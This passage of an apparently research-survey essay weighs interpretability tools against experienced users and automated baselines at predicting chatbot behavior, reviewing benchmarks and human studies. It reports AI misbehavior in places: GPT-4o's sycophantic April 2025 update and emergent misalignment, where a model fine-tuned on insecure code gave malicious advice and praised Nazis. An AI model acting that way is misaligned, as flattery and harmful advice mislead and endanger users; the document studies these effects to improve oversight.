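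Even a successful intervention can leave it unclear what a part of a model represents. Lee and colleagues imagine a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and has a single neuron that controls the doctor's gender, which comes out as the masculine "el". In the model's training text, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might represent "doctor", in which case the model is biased, or it might represent "male", in which case the neuron is no evidence of bias. Under both interpretations, the same neuron causes the output, and the predictions for sentences like those in training are the same. A sentence about a male teacher would distinguish them, because the neuron should respond to it only if it represents "male".

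Lee and colleagues therefore treat prediction as the way to decide between rival causal accounts. An intervention also tests a prediction, since the claim that a feature causes a behavior implies that switching the feature off will change the behavior. The third argument is a sound objection to scoring tools only on ordinary conversations with an unaltered model, but it doesn't show that an explanation can be good without predicting anything.

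Comparing tools with experienced users on intervention questions would be odd, because the users have never seen the chatbot with a feature switched off. They might still do well, since the feature's label strongly suggests the answer. Anyone told that a feature means "user disagrees" will guess that the chatbot backs down less often without it.

### Repairing models and suggesting hypotheses

Doctors value MRI scans for more than forecasts. In Amodei's analogy, a doctor uses a scan to find the disease, prescribes a drug, and uses a second scan to check whether the treatment is working. If a tool showed developers which part of the chatbot made it give in, and they fixed that part, they might not care whether anyone's predictions had improved.

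Lee and colleagues give a medical example of repair. A concept bottleneck model must base its output on concepts that experts chose, such as bone spurs in an X-ray. In a study of knee arthritis, one such model performed significantly better when experts could correct its concepts. Lee and colleagues rate these models as falsifiable but not predictive, so a method can apparently be good for repair without being good for prediction. However, the experts' concepts don't transfer easily to other tasks.

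Another use of interpretability tools has even less to do with prediction. Sharkey and colleagues describe "microscope AI", in which researchers study a network to learn about the world. Some researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a chess-playing system, and taught them to top grandmasters. The grandmasters wanted to play better chess, so they didn't need to predict AlphaZero's next move.

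Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, turn this idea into a standard. They would judge interpretability research by the decisions people make because of it, provided those decisions serve some purpose outside interpretability. Their criteria are how precisely the research specifies the action and how well the benefits have been tested. This is a demanding standard. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who considered them insufficiently actionable.

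Judging tools by their usefulness still means comparing them with experienced users, but at fixing a model's behavior instead of predicting it. Orgad and colleagues want tools to do better than prompting and fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), and they cite a benchmark, AxBench, on which these two often beat interpretability methods at steering a model's behavior. Experienced users are good at prompting. A user who knows the chatbot well might stop it from backing down by adding one instruction, such as "Change your answer only if I give you a reason." If that works as well as switching off a feature, and has fewer side effects, the user has fixed the problem better than the tool.

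Repairing a model also depends on prediction, because developers who have altered a chatbot need to know how it will behave in conversations they haven't tried. Sharkey and colleagues count prediction among the field's goals, and they also hope to predict which abilities will appear as a model trains. They consider predicting a system's behavior in advance harder than monitoring it, but more desirable. It is therefore hard to argue that prediction isn't a purpose of interpretability tools, though it is clearly not the only one.

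A tool could also be useful as a source of ideas. Lee and colleagues imagine that nobody has thought of gender bias in translation. A researcher looks inside a model, finds that its features for professions and for gender are entangled, and writes test sentences about female doctors to see whether the model mistranslates them. A tool used this way could be wrong most of the time and still be worth having, because researchers can easily check each idea by running the model.

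This example is hypothetical. In a real case that Lee and colleagues discuss, people found the problem without such a tool. Models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it. Researchers discovered that the models could often use a shortcut and answer correctly after seeing only one of the two sentences. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people often discover such flaws by chance or intuition. A tool therefore deserves credit for a hypothesis only if people would not have guessed it anyway, and researchers can test whether they would have.

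Not all supporters of practical work ask for understanding. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* urges researchers to seek empirical feedback on proxy tasks, and its scope includes much work that isn't mechanistic. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* accepts that such work can be useful, but warns that usefulness is not the same as understanding and says researchers should be honest about which they are pursuing. On this view, developers could adopt a tool because it repairs models well without accepting its explanation of why the chatbot backed down. If they want others to believe that explanation, successful repairs may not be enough, because a change to a model can work for reasons its designers have misunderstood.

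## The case for automated baselines instead of people

Most researchers who test how well interpretability tools predict model behavior compare them with an automated baseline instead of an experienced user, because any laboratory can run the baseline cheaply and as often as it likes.

Automated baselines save many hours of human work. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) presented an early automated test of simulatability and checked it against ten human labellers, who each worked 40 hours and together covered 1,848 prompts. At that rate, people would need almost 3,900 hours to go once through all 18,000 of the benchmark's test questions. A language model can repeat them every time a researcher adjusts a tool, with no memory of the answers from earlier runs.

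Experienced users are also hard to find when a model is new. At release, nobody outside the company has months of practice with it, yet that may be when developers and regulators most want to know what they can learn from a tool.

### A ladder of baselines

The possible baselines for the Canberra conversation form a ladder, on which each rung uses more knowledge than the one below:

1. The base rate treats every conversation alike.
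2. A nearest-neighbor predictor finds the most similar past conversation and predicts that the chatbot will do the same again.
3. A language model reads only the transcript.
4. A language model reads the transcript along with many past transcripts from the same chatbot.
5. An experienced person draws on months of use.

More knowledge doesn't guarantee better predictions, so a tool that beats the baseline on one rung hasn't necessarily beaten those on all the lower rungs. Mills and colleagues tested the first, second and fourth rungs on yes/no questions about 12 safety-related topics, including sycophancy and power-seeking. Each question came from a template, which was a short scenario with five blanks. The test questions filled some of the blanks with phrases that appeared in none of the past examples. The questions had no objectively right answers, so a predictor couldn't succeed just by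 knowing the subject.

Mills and colleagues scored forecasts by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's actual behavior. If the model outputs "yes" with probability *p* and the forecast is *q*, the divergence is *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)). A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 70% when the true probability is 90% scores about 0.12. The forecasts covered two models, Flan-Alpaca, with 3 billion parameters, and Vicuna, with 7 billion.

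| Predictor | Flan-Alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Average of past answers | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Average of three nearest neighbors | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Logistic regression on the question's text | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 with ten past examples | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4 with ten past examples and explanations | 0.09–0.10 | 0.08–0.10 |

For Flan-Alpaca, the most similar past question was a worse predictor than the average of all past questions. GPT-4 outperformed all the statistical rules, but it beat logistic regression, a standard method that any laptop can run, by only 0.01.

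The explanations included the models' own reasons for their answers and lists of the words that seemed to matter most. None of the four kinds reliably improved GPT-4's forecasts. To check that GPT-4 could use an explanation, Mills and colleagues had it predict an artificial model whose answers depended on a weighted sum of five numbers. With examples alone, GPT-4 scored 0.54, worse than the simple average's 0.41 (lower is better). When it also saw the weights, its score improved to 0.16. So a good enough explanation could help GPT-4 a great deal, but the real explanation methods apparently didn't produce one.

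Later tests, including those by Karvonen and colleagues and by Zhong and colleagues, make the same kind of comparison with newer tools.

### Standing in for a person

A language model can replace a person as the reader who uses a tool's output, or as the forecaster whose predictions the tool has to beat. The first role requires the model to respond to explanations much as a person would. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) assumed this in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, where they trained small "agent" models to copy another model's answers, with and without highlighted words. They treated the agent's improvement as an estimate of how useful the highlights would be to people, citing earlier work in which the two were correlated. Even if that is right, it only supports ranking explanation methods, not estimating how accurate a person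 would be.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared predictions by people and language models. Twenty-eight student volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Language models acting as judges did the same task. A judge's prediction matched the human one 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them.

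That agreement is low. Two people flipping coins would agree half the time, and two predictors who are each right 61% of the time, as the volunteers were without explanations, would agree on 52% of questions even if their mistakes were unrelated. The stronger judge, GPT-4.1, did not resemble people more closely. Its agreement averages about 57% in both conditions, while the overall figures match those for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

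Agreement also depended on how the question changed. When the new version added a relevant fact, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the volunteers agreed on 78% of questions before seeing explanations. When the new version reversed an assumption, for example by asking what would happen if France had a president instead of a king, they agreed on only 35%. Each figure comes from only about 50 questions.

The judges also seemed to benefit far more from explanations. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points on average and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by about 31, compared with 2 points for the volunteers. But much of this difference comes from the scoring. The judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas the volunteers always had to choose. On one set of questions, explanations mostly made GPT-4.1 answer more often. Its overall accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, but its accuracy on the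 questions it attempted rose only from 83.5% to 88.6%.

When a baseline serves as a rival, its agreement with people hardly matters as long as it predicts well. In the test by Mills and colleagues, GPT-4 predicted better than the human labellers on almost all the tasks they compared. GPT-4 is therefore harder to beat than those labellers, but it may be a worse test of whether a tool helps people. On questions about hiring, for instance, some explanations helped the labellers, while GPT-4 did equally well without them. Mills and colleagues concluded that their benchmark was more likely to miss a real benefit to people than to show a false one.

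### Forecasting the world and forecasting models

Language models now have a strong record at forecasting in general, which might seem to qualify them to replace experienced users. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus between teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot this time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similarly close result on another benchmark.

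These contests concern events such as Tesla's quarterly deliveries or a stock market listing by OpenAI. Metaculus reports that the bot that won its spring 2026 contest searched for news through several services before making a forecast. Metaculus's own bots received a news summary and a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. Journalists write plenty about Tesla, but they don't report on whether a week-old chatbot will abandon Canberra as its answer. The reminder might not help either, because a new version of a chatbot can behave quite differently from the last one.

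Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Alignment Forecasting*. They asked language models to predict the effects of fine-tuning, which can make a model misbehave broadly even if the training examples have only one narrow flaw. A typical question would be whether GPT-4.1 will become more deceptive after training on 1,000 conversations in which an assistant praises bad business ideas.

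To determine whether misbehavior had emerged, Chen and colleagues gave each model 200 multiple-choice questions about each type of misbehavior, 20 times before the training and 20 times after. They counted misbehavior as emerging only if the model chose the bad option significantly more often after training and the increase was larger than harmless training would cause. The final test had 426 cases, all involving training data and models that were new to the forecasters. Misbehavior emerged in 22% of them.

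Leading language models did badly at this, with AUROCs ranging from 0.48 to 0.653. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. A baseline that used only how often each type of misbehavior had emerged in earlier runs scored 0.713. When models forecast the effects on themselves, they scored 0.448, which is worse than guessing. That result does not cover models trained to predict themselves.

The language models seem to have lacked relevant history. When three of them were also given what had happened to weaker models after training on the same data, their scores rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the gain came from the first such example. Adding this history is roughly the step from the third rung of the ladder to the fourth, although the history came from other models.

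### Prediction from training data

Chen and colleagues then built a better forecaster that uses neither the model's internals nor anyone's experience of using it. A language model first samples the training data and writes a short report on anything in it that might corrupt a model. A second language model reads the report and scores how coherently the data pushes toward each type of misbehavior. Logistic regression then combines four numbers:

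- *α*, how often this type of misbehavior emerged in earlier training runs;
- *γ*, the data's score for this type of misbehavior;
- *B*, the data's highest score for any type;
- *b*, how often the model already chose the bad option before training.

Each number enters the formula as its distance from the average, in standard deviations. The probability of misbehavior is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = −1.97 + 0.96*α* − 0.50*γ* + 2.40*B* − 0.19*b*. If all four are average, *z* is −1.97 and the forecast is 12%. If the data scores one standard deviation above average on both *γ* and *B*, the forecast rises to 48%. *γ* and *B* nearly always rise together, so the negative weight on *γ* doesn't mean that worse data is safer. Leaving *γ* out made no real difference to the results.

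This forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its probabilities were well calibrated. GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four numbers but not the formula. It ranked the cases almost as well (0.785) but was much worse calibrated.

The base rate's AUROC of 0.713 reflects only that some types of misbehavior emerge more often than others. For any given type, it gives the same forecast for every dataset, so its AUROC was exactly 0.5 when Chen and colleagues compared only cases of the same type. The full forecaster scored about 0.79 on this comparison because it also used the contents of each dataset.

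The forecaster has a similar weakness. Three of its four numbers are the same whichever model a developer plans to train, and the fourth predicts very little. Chen and colleagues accept that the forecaster mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is, with a weak correction for the model. Yet in the earlier training runs, differences between models accounted for 19% of the variation in outcomes. Up to 40% came from how particular models reacted to particular datasets, though the 40% includes random noise.

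A developer who has the training data can already get a reasonable forecast by having a language model read it. An interpretability tool that warns of sycophancy after fine-tuning should improve on that forecast, and it could do so because it examines the particular model being trained. Experienced users can't make this forecast in quite the same way, because nobody has used the fine-tuned model yet, but someone who knew the original model well might still have a view on how it would react to the new data.

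### Months with one model

Automated baselines lack long experience with a single model. In the test by Mills and colleagues, GPT-4 was given ten past answers before each forecast, whereas a daily user may have seen thousands of replies. The user also chooses what to try next, often because the last reply was surprising. A model that reads transcripts may even have finished training before the chatbot came out.

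A laboratory could give a language model thousands of past conversations with the chatbot, or let it question the chatbot for a week. The model would then be a much closer substitute for an experienced user, and still cheaper than a person. The extra material might not improve its predictions. When Chen and colleagues showed their forecasters 200 or 350 rows of training data instead of 100, the forecasts got slightly worse. But rows of training data are not records of how a model behaves, so the result is weak evidence about whether a long history of conversations would help.

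The people in these comparisons didn't have long experience with the model either. The labellers who lost to GPT-4 saw the same ten examples as it did. Most of the volunteers in Hong and Roth's experiment used language models often, but the instructions called GPT-4 only "the robot", so volunteers who knew GPT-4 well had no reason to use that knowledge. GPT-4's win over the labellers therefore shows that it can beat newcomers with the same information. A tool could beat GPT-4 on the same questions and still lose to someone who has used the model every day for a year.

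## How well people predict language models

No published study seems to have scored daily users' predictions of what a particular chatbot will do. Most researchers who measure people's predictions recruit members of the public and first show them a few of the model's answers. The few studies of experienced users mostly test related skills, such as recognizing AI-written text.

### Ordinary users

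Someone who sees a chatbot solve a college physics problem may assume that it can also do elementary arithmetic. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of this kind of reasoning. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks and covered subjects from law to logic puzzles.

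Most randomly chosen pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, so Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to find pairs that would change them. BERT learned to predict revisions with an AUROC of 0.81, while GPT-4, given ten examples, reached 0.64. People's inferences about language models are evidently regular enough for a small model to learn. BERT predicted that people would revise their estimates 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after seeing a right one.

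People who generalize like this can get worse results from a better model. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user who correctly works out the weaker model's limits will give it only arithmetic, which it will get right. A user who sees the stronger model handle multivariable calculus may trust it with all mathematics. If the questions are split evenly among the three kinds, it will then get a third of them wrong.

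To look for this effect in eight real models, Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate *b*, the probability people would give a model of answering a question correctly after seeing it answer another. The model scored *b* if it got the question right and *α*(1 − *b*) if it got it wrong, where *α* sets how much worse a mistake is than a missed opportunity. They then scaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. GPT-4 had the highest score of the eight (0.569) at *α* = 1, which suits a user who needs to be 50% sure before relying on the model, but the lowest (0.379) at *α* = 99, which suits a user who needs to be 99% sure.

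The claim that more capable models can do worse on the cases people choose rests on this reversal, which is small. The best score at *α* = 99 was 0.392, for Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters. Wrong answers account for nearly the whole score at that setting, so the figures imply that people would have given either model a roughly 60% chance of being right on questions it got wrong. Nobody in the survey forecast GPT-4's answers directly, because the questions were about unnamed models and the beliefs came from BERT. The result therefore concerns first impressions of models that are now long out of date.

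*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports a similar mistake. People expected an AI agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it.

A more recent experiment suggests that people do adjust to the errors they see, though not by much. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Under the rules, they did best by bidding exactly what they thought the chance was worth. Someone who expected the same success rate on the new diagrams would have bid 45 cents after seeing one error, 35 after three and 25 after five. The average bids were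 27, 24 and 21 cents.

The bids fell by 6 cents, while the value from the simple calculation fell by 20. The bids are imperfect forecasts because participants had to write their own prompts for the new diagrams and may have doubted their own skill or disliked gambling. The average bid also did not differ significantly according to whether the tool had failed on the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants may still have noticed the pattern, since they could have bid less on one kind of diagram and more on the other, leaving the average unchanged.

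People can also learn a model's weaknesses from a list. In an earlier study, researchers taught people which kinds of question a language model tends to get wrong, but the lessons didn't make people more accurate when they answered questions with the model's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, argue that accuracy was the wrong measure, because a person may rightly expect the model to fail and still not know the answer. When they measured how well people anticipated the model's failures, teaching helped.

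Teaching people about a model's failures is useful only if those failures follow patterns worth teaching. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of problem that a model got wrong at least one time in three. Among 4,900 school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such types, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. If this holds for newer models, what long-time users know about their failures will be harder to write down as a short list, and perhaps harder to learn at all.

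*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that people keep misjudging what an AI system can do even after repeated use, because its true capability is hard to learn. If so, someone who has used a model daily for a year may still predict its behavior poorly.

### A public forecasting game

In August 2023 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini put a game online in which anyone could estimate the probability that GPT-4 would answer a question correctly. The 28 questions began with the capital of France and went on to chess, Wordle and drawing the American flag. Carlini (2023) explained in *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* that many people spoke confidently about what language models could never do without seeming to know what current ones could do.

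The game used log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a player gave to what happened, so lower is better. A 50% forecast scores 0.69 whether it is right or wrong. A 90% forecast scores 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong, and a 99.9% forecast scores 6.91 if it is wrong.

One of the game's results pages lists other players' average loss on each question. A player who entered 50% every time would have a loss of 0.69. The other players did worse than that on 26 of the 28 questions, all except the capital of France and a problem in integration by parts. Their loss across all the questions averages about 1.40, twice the loss from always entering 50%.

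These players may still have known a good deal about GPT-4. Someone who is right about 80% of the time but 99.9% sure of every answer has an average loss of 1.38. The scores are strong evidence of overconfidence, but much weaker evidence that the players couldn't tell easy questions from hard ones. Carlini also asked people to send in questions that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses, which makes the test harder than everyday use. The averages combine GPT-4's regular users with people who had barely tried it. Carlini also warns that current models probably behave very differently from GPT-4.

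### Frequent users and AI-written text

Long experience with language models made a large difference in how well people recognized AI-written articles in one study. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to judge whether a person or a language model had written each article. Half of the 300 articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and models wrote the other half using the same titles and subtitles. Five frequent users judged all 300 articles and four other people judged 60, for a total of 1,740 judgments, although the total in the paper's introduction is 1,790.

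The four others either didn't use language models or didn't use them for writing. They identified 57% of the AI-written articles but also mistook about half of the human-written ones for AI, so they did little better than chance. Their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5. On the same 60 articles, the frequent users identified 93% of the AI-written ones and mistook only about 4% of the human-written ones for AI. Their average confidence was not much higher, at 4.39.

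Russell and colleagues started with one frequent user, who could tell AI-written text from human writing almost perfectly. They then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, who all did about as well, so the first result was probably not a fluke. The results were surprising because Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko (2024) had concluded from a review of the research, *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, that people could no longer reliably tell the two apart. Studies that recruit people regardless of experience would miss a small group who can.

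When the five frequent users voted on each of the 300 articles, the majority was wrong about one. Individually they were wrong about 9% of the time on average, so pooling their judgments accounted for much of this success. The best automatic detector, a commercial program called Pangram, caught 98% of the AI-written articles with 2% false alarms. A version of Pangram built for disguised text caught 99.3%, the same share as the vote, with slightly more false alarms. Other detectors did much worse. Of the 30 articles that OpenAI's o1-pro had written in a deliberately human style, the vote caught all of them and an open-source detector called Binoculars caught two.

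Such expertise can quickly go out of date. One of the five annotators caught 93% of GPT-4o's articles even after paraphrasing meant to hide their origin, but only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of the disguised ones. According to Russell and colleagues, the annotator had relied too much on signs of informality. The other four did well on the new model, although none of them had seen one like it.

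The frequent users could explain part of what they knew. They pointed to words common in AI text, such as "crucial" and "testament", to formulaic structure, and to vaguely optimistic conclusions. Russell and colleagues compiled these explanations into a guidebook and gave it to GPT-4o, whose detection rate rose only from 71% to 76%. False alarms also rose, and GPT-4o still missed nearly all of the disguised articles.

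The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who popularized the idea of tacit knowledge, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognize a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. The guidebook's small effect fits this idea, though GPT-4o may instead have been bad at applying good advice.

A reader can be good at recognizing AI text and still be bad at predicting what a model will write. Suppose a certain phrase appears in 20% of AI-written articles and 0.1% of human-written ones. If half of all articles are AI-written, a reader who spots the phrase can be 99.5% sure that a model wrote the article. But a reader who predicts that the model's next article will contain the phrase will be wrong 80% of the time. The frequent users judged finished texts, and nobody asked them to predict what a model would write next or whether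 it would abandon Canberra as its answer.

### OpenAI's testers

The testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update of April 2025 were judging a model's behavior, and OpenAI has explained why its other checks missed the problem. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

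OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its pre-release checks didn't test for it. By the company's account, the testers hadn't identified sycophancy as the problem either, and it gave more weight to good quantitative results than to the testers' unease about the model.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

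The ratings probably helped make OpenAI's model sycophantic, and then misled the company into seeing the result as an improvement, because users who enjoy flattery approve of a model that flatters them. The testers instead judged whether the model behaved as its designers intended, and their experience seems to have helped them do this.

As a forecasting record, though, the episode is one vague warning that people remember because it came true. GPT-4o had received five major updates in its first year. If testers had felt uneasy about all of them, OpenAI could have learned nothing from their unease about this one. Measuring how well testers' unease predicts problems would require counting the false alarms too. OpenAI had no such count when it promised to let qualitative warnings block future launches.

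No published study appears to have scored red-teamers' forecasts of model behavior. Their successes don't show how well they predict, because one success after hundreds of attempts can be a valuable result even if they expected every attempt to work.

### Researchers and a surprising result

In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not tell the user about them. The model then gave malicious advice and praised Nazis in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley's group called this effect emergent misalignment, and Chen and colleagues later asked language models to forecast it.

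Before publishing, Evans's team tested whether other researchers would have predicted its results. Researchers who didn't know the results read a long list of possible experimental outcomes, with the real ones mixed in, and rated how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility toward humans. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Evans's description of the survey in *On Emergent Misalignment*.

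This design works much better than asking people afterwards. When several people online called the paper's result obvious, Evans could reply that researchers had not expected it. Janus, the whisperer behind Loom, asked those people why they had never mentioned it before, and thought very few would have predicted it. The writer Colin Fraser said he had predicted the result, but Mowshowitz notes that Fraser had predicted only that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways.

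*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes a preregistered survey in which experts "failed to predict this result", but Evans called it a "little survey" in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. A rating of surprise is also less precise than a probability. A researcher who gives each of 20 strange outcomes a 5% chance should expect one of them to happen, and would be both surprised and well calibrated when it did. People also tend to write papers about results that surprise them, so a survey about one of those results is likely to make experts look bad at prediction.

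How wrong the researchers were depends partly on how strong emergent misalignment is. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Ed and Anna trained small models on material such as bad medical advice, and the models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. But a commenter on their post pointed out that the original GPT-4o model gave such answers to 20% of the questions its creators selected for their main result, and to only 5.7% of a preregistered set. A version of GPT-4o trained to accept harmful requests gave misaligned answers to 5.2% of that set. The commenter considered the step from bad medical advice to other bad advice much less remarkable than the step from bad code to bad advice. Ed and Anna disagreed because their models, after training on bad medical advice, recommended pyramid schemes and murder.

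Betley's account of the discovery is evidence that black-box investigation is useful, although nobody had predicted the result. The team had trained the insecure-code models for an earlier project on whether models can describe their own learned behavior. When the researchers asked these models whether they were aligned with human values, the models gave unusually low self-ratings. The team then checked whether those ratings were accurate. They used no interpretability tools.

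Researchers can do better when predicting the general progress of their field. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-4o and people with AI expertise read the same evidence about 100 AI-related advances and tried to predict them. The people answered 73.0% of yes/no questions and 67% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 52.5% and 40% for GPT-4o. Many of the advances had already happened when the people took part, and although they were told to skip any they recognized, partial memories could have helped them. GPT-4o is also weak by current standards. The study tested predictions about research progress rather than about how a chatbot will reply.

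### When intuition deserves trust

Psychologists have studied the same problem in other professions. Daniel Kahneman was known for research on the errors of intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein for research on the skill of firefighters and nurses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. For example, the freelancers who scored near chance had a confidence of 4.03.

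A single version of a chatbot is a fairly regular environment. Its replies vary, but how often it backs down over Canberra should stay about the same as long as the company doesn't change the model or its instructions. Companies change both often, however. A user who had learned GPT-4o's habits would have met a different version on April 25, 2025, and the previous one again a few days later. Experience with one account may also not carry over to another, because OpenAI has seen memory features, which let a chatbot draw on earlier conversations, make sycophancy worse in some cases.

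Users get excellent feedback on visible behavior, such as an apology. The frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study probably had similar feedback before they were hired, because a person who edits ChatGPT's drafts every day reads thousands of sentences and knows where each one came from. Users get no feedback on hidden states, and feedback on some visible mistakes comes late, as when a programmer discovers a subtle bug in a model's code months afterwards. Few people write down what they expect before they press Enter, which makes it harder to learn from daily use because they can easily believe afterwards that they had known all along.

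Kahneman and Klein's conditions therefore support trusting experienced users' predictions about common, visible behavior of a model they have used recently, but give little reason to trust their predictions about rare failures, hidden states or a newly released version.

Even where intuition is good, a formula may predict just as well. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared trained professionals' judgments with simple statistical rules, on matters such as whether a parolee would reoffend. The rules did at least as well in almost every study. One reason is that a rule gives the same weight to the same cue every time, while a person may weigh it differently after a bad night or a memorable case.

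For the Canberra conversation, a rule of this kind might combine the model's confidence in its first answer with the subject and the wording of the objection. An experienced user would have to predict better than that rule to show special insight. That could be hard, since logistic regression did almost as well as GPT-4 in the test by Mills and colleagues.

Meehl saw a place for human judgment. A formula may correctly predict that a certain man goes to the cinema on Friday nights, but somebody who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. A long-time user who notices that a chatbot has sounded different since yesterday may have found a similar exception, as OpenAI's testers did. But people may see exceptions too often, and a user who overrules the formula in every second conversation will probably score worse than the formula alone.

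### No direct contest

No published study appears to have compared experienced users with interpretability tools on the same predictions. Russell and colleagues compared frequent users with detectors that read only the text, and tested them on recognizing machine-written text rather than predicting model behavior. Karvonen and colleagues compared interpretability tools with a language model. Mills and colleagues scored people's predictions of a model's answers, but those people were new to the model, and most of the explanations tested came from outside it.

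Indirect comparison doesn't work either, because the scores measure different things. A 99.3% detection rate can't be compared with an AUROC for backing down, and a log loss on 28 tricky questions is weak evidence of performance on ordinary ones. Claims that long-time users would predict model behavior better than current tools, or worse, are so far untested.

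## Whether explanations improve people's predictions

Several research groups have tested whether people predict a model's behavior better after seeing explanations of it. In most cases the explanations added little.

### Four controls

When researchers test whether an explanation improves people's predictions, they can easily credit it with correct predictions people would have made without it. In 2020, Hase and Bansal combined four controls; earlier experiments had used only some of them.

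The researchers kept the explained examples separate from the test questions, since an explanation can reveal the answer. For example, someone might read that the chatbot dropped Canberra because the user objected, and then be asked whether it dropped Canberra. They compared explained examples with the same examples unexplained, because people learn something about a model by watching it. They chose questions so that the model got half of them wrong. Otherwise, a person who knows some geography could predict most of an accurate chatbot's answers without knowing anything about the chatbot. They also required a prediction on every question, since some explanations apply to only a few inputs and would look better than they are if people could skip the rest.

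Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics predicted the outputs of small neural networks, giving 2,166 responses. The networks either classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative or predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples, predicted the output on new ones, studied the same 16 again with explanations, and then repeated their predictions. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output on an edited input before and after reading an explanation of the output on the original.

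The experiment compared five kinds of explanation, and most students saw only one of them. LIME approximates the network's behavior around a single input with a simple weighted sum, and lists the words or facts that count most. Anchor gives a rule, for example that the output is almost certain when a particular word is present. The decision-boundary method shows a series of small edits that would reverse the output. The prototype method uses a network built to classify each input by its resemblance to stored examples, and shows the closest example. The fifth kind combined the other four.

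The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw the explanations. The two middle columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
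| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Without explanations, students predicted correctly about 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on census records. Only two of the 20 changes in accuracy with explanations were statistically significant: LIME on census records (p = 0.014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). With 20 comparisons, about one should pass the 5% threshold by chance, so the evidence for either method is modest. But the margins of error were about ±8 to ±13 percentage points, so the experiment could also have missed some useful gains.

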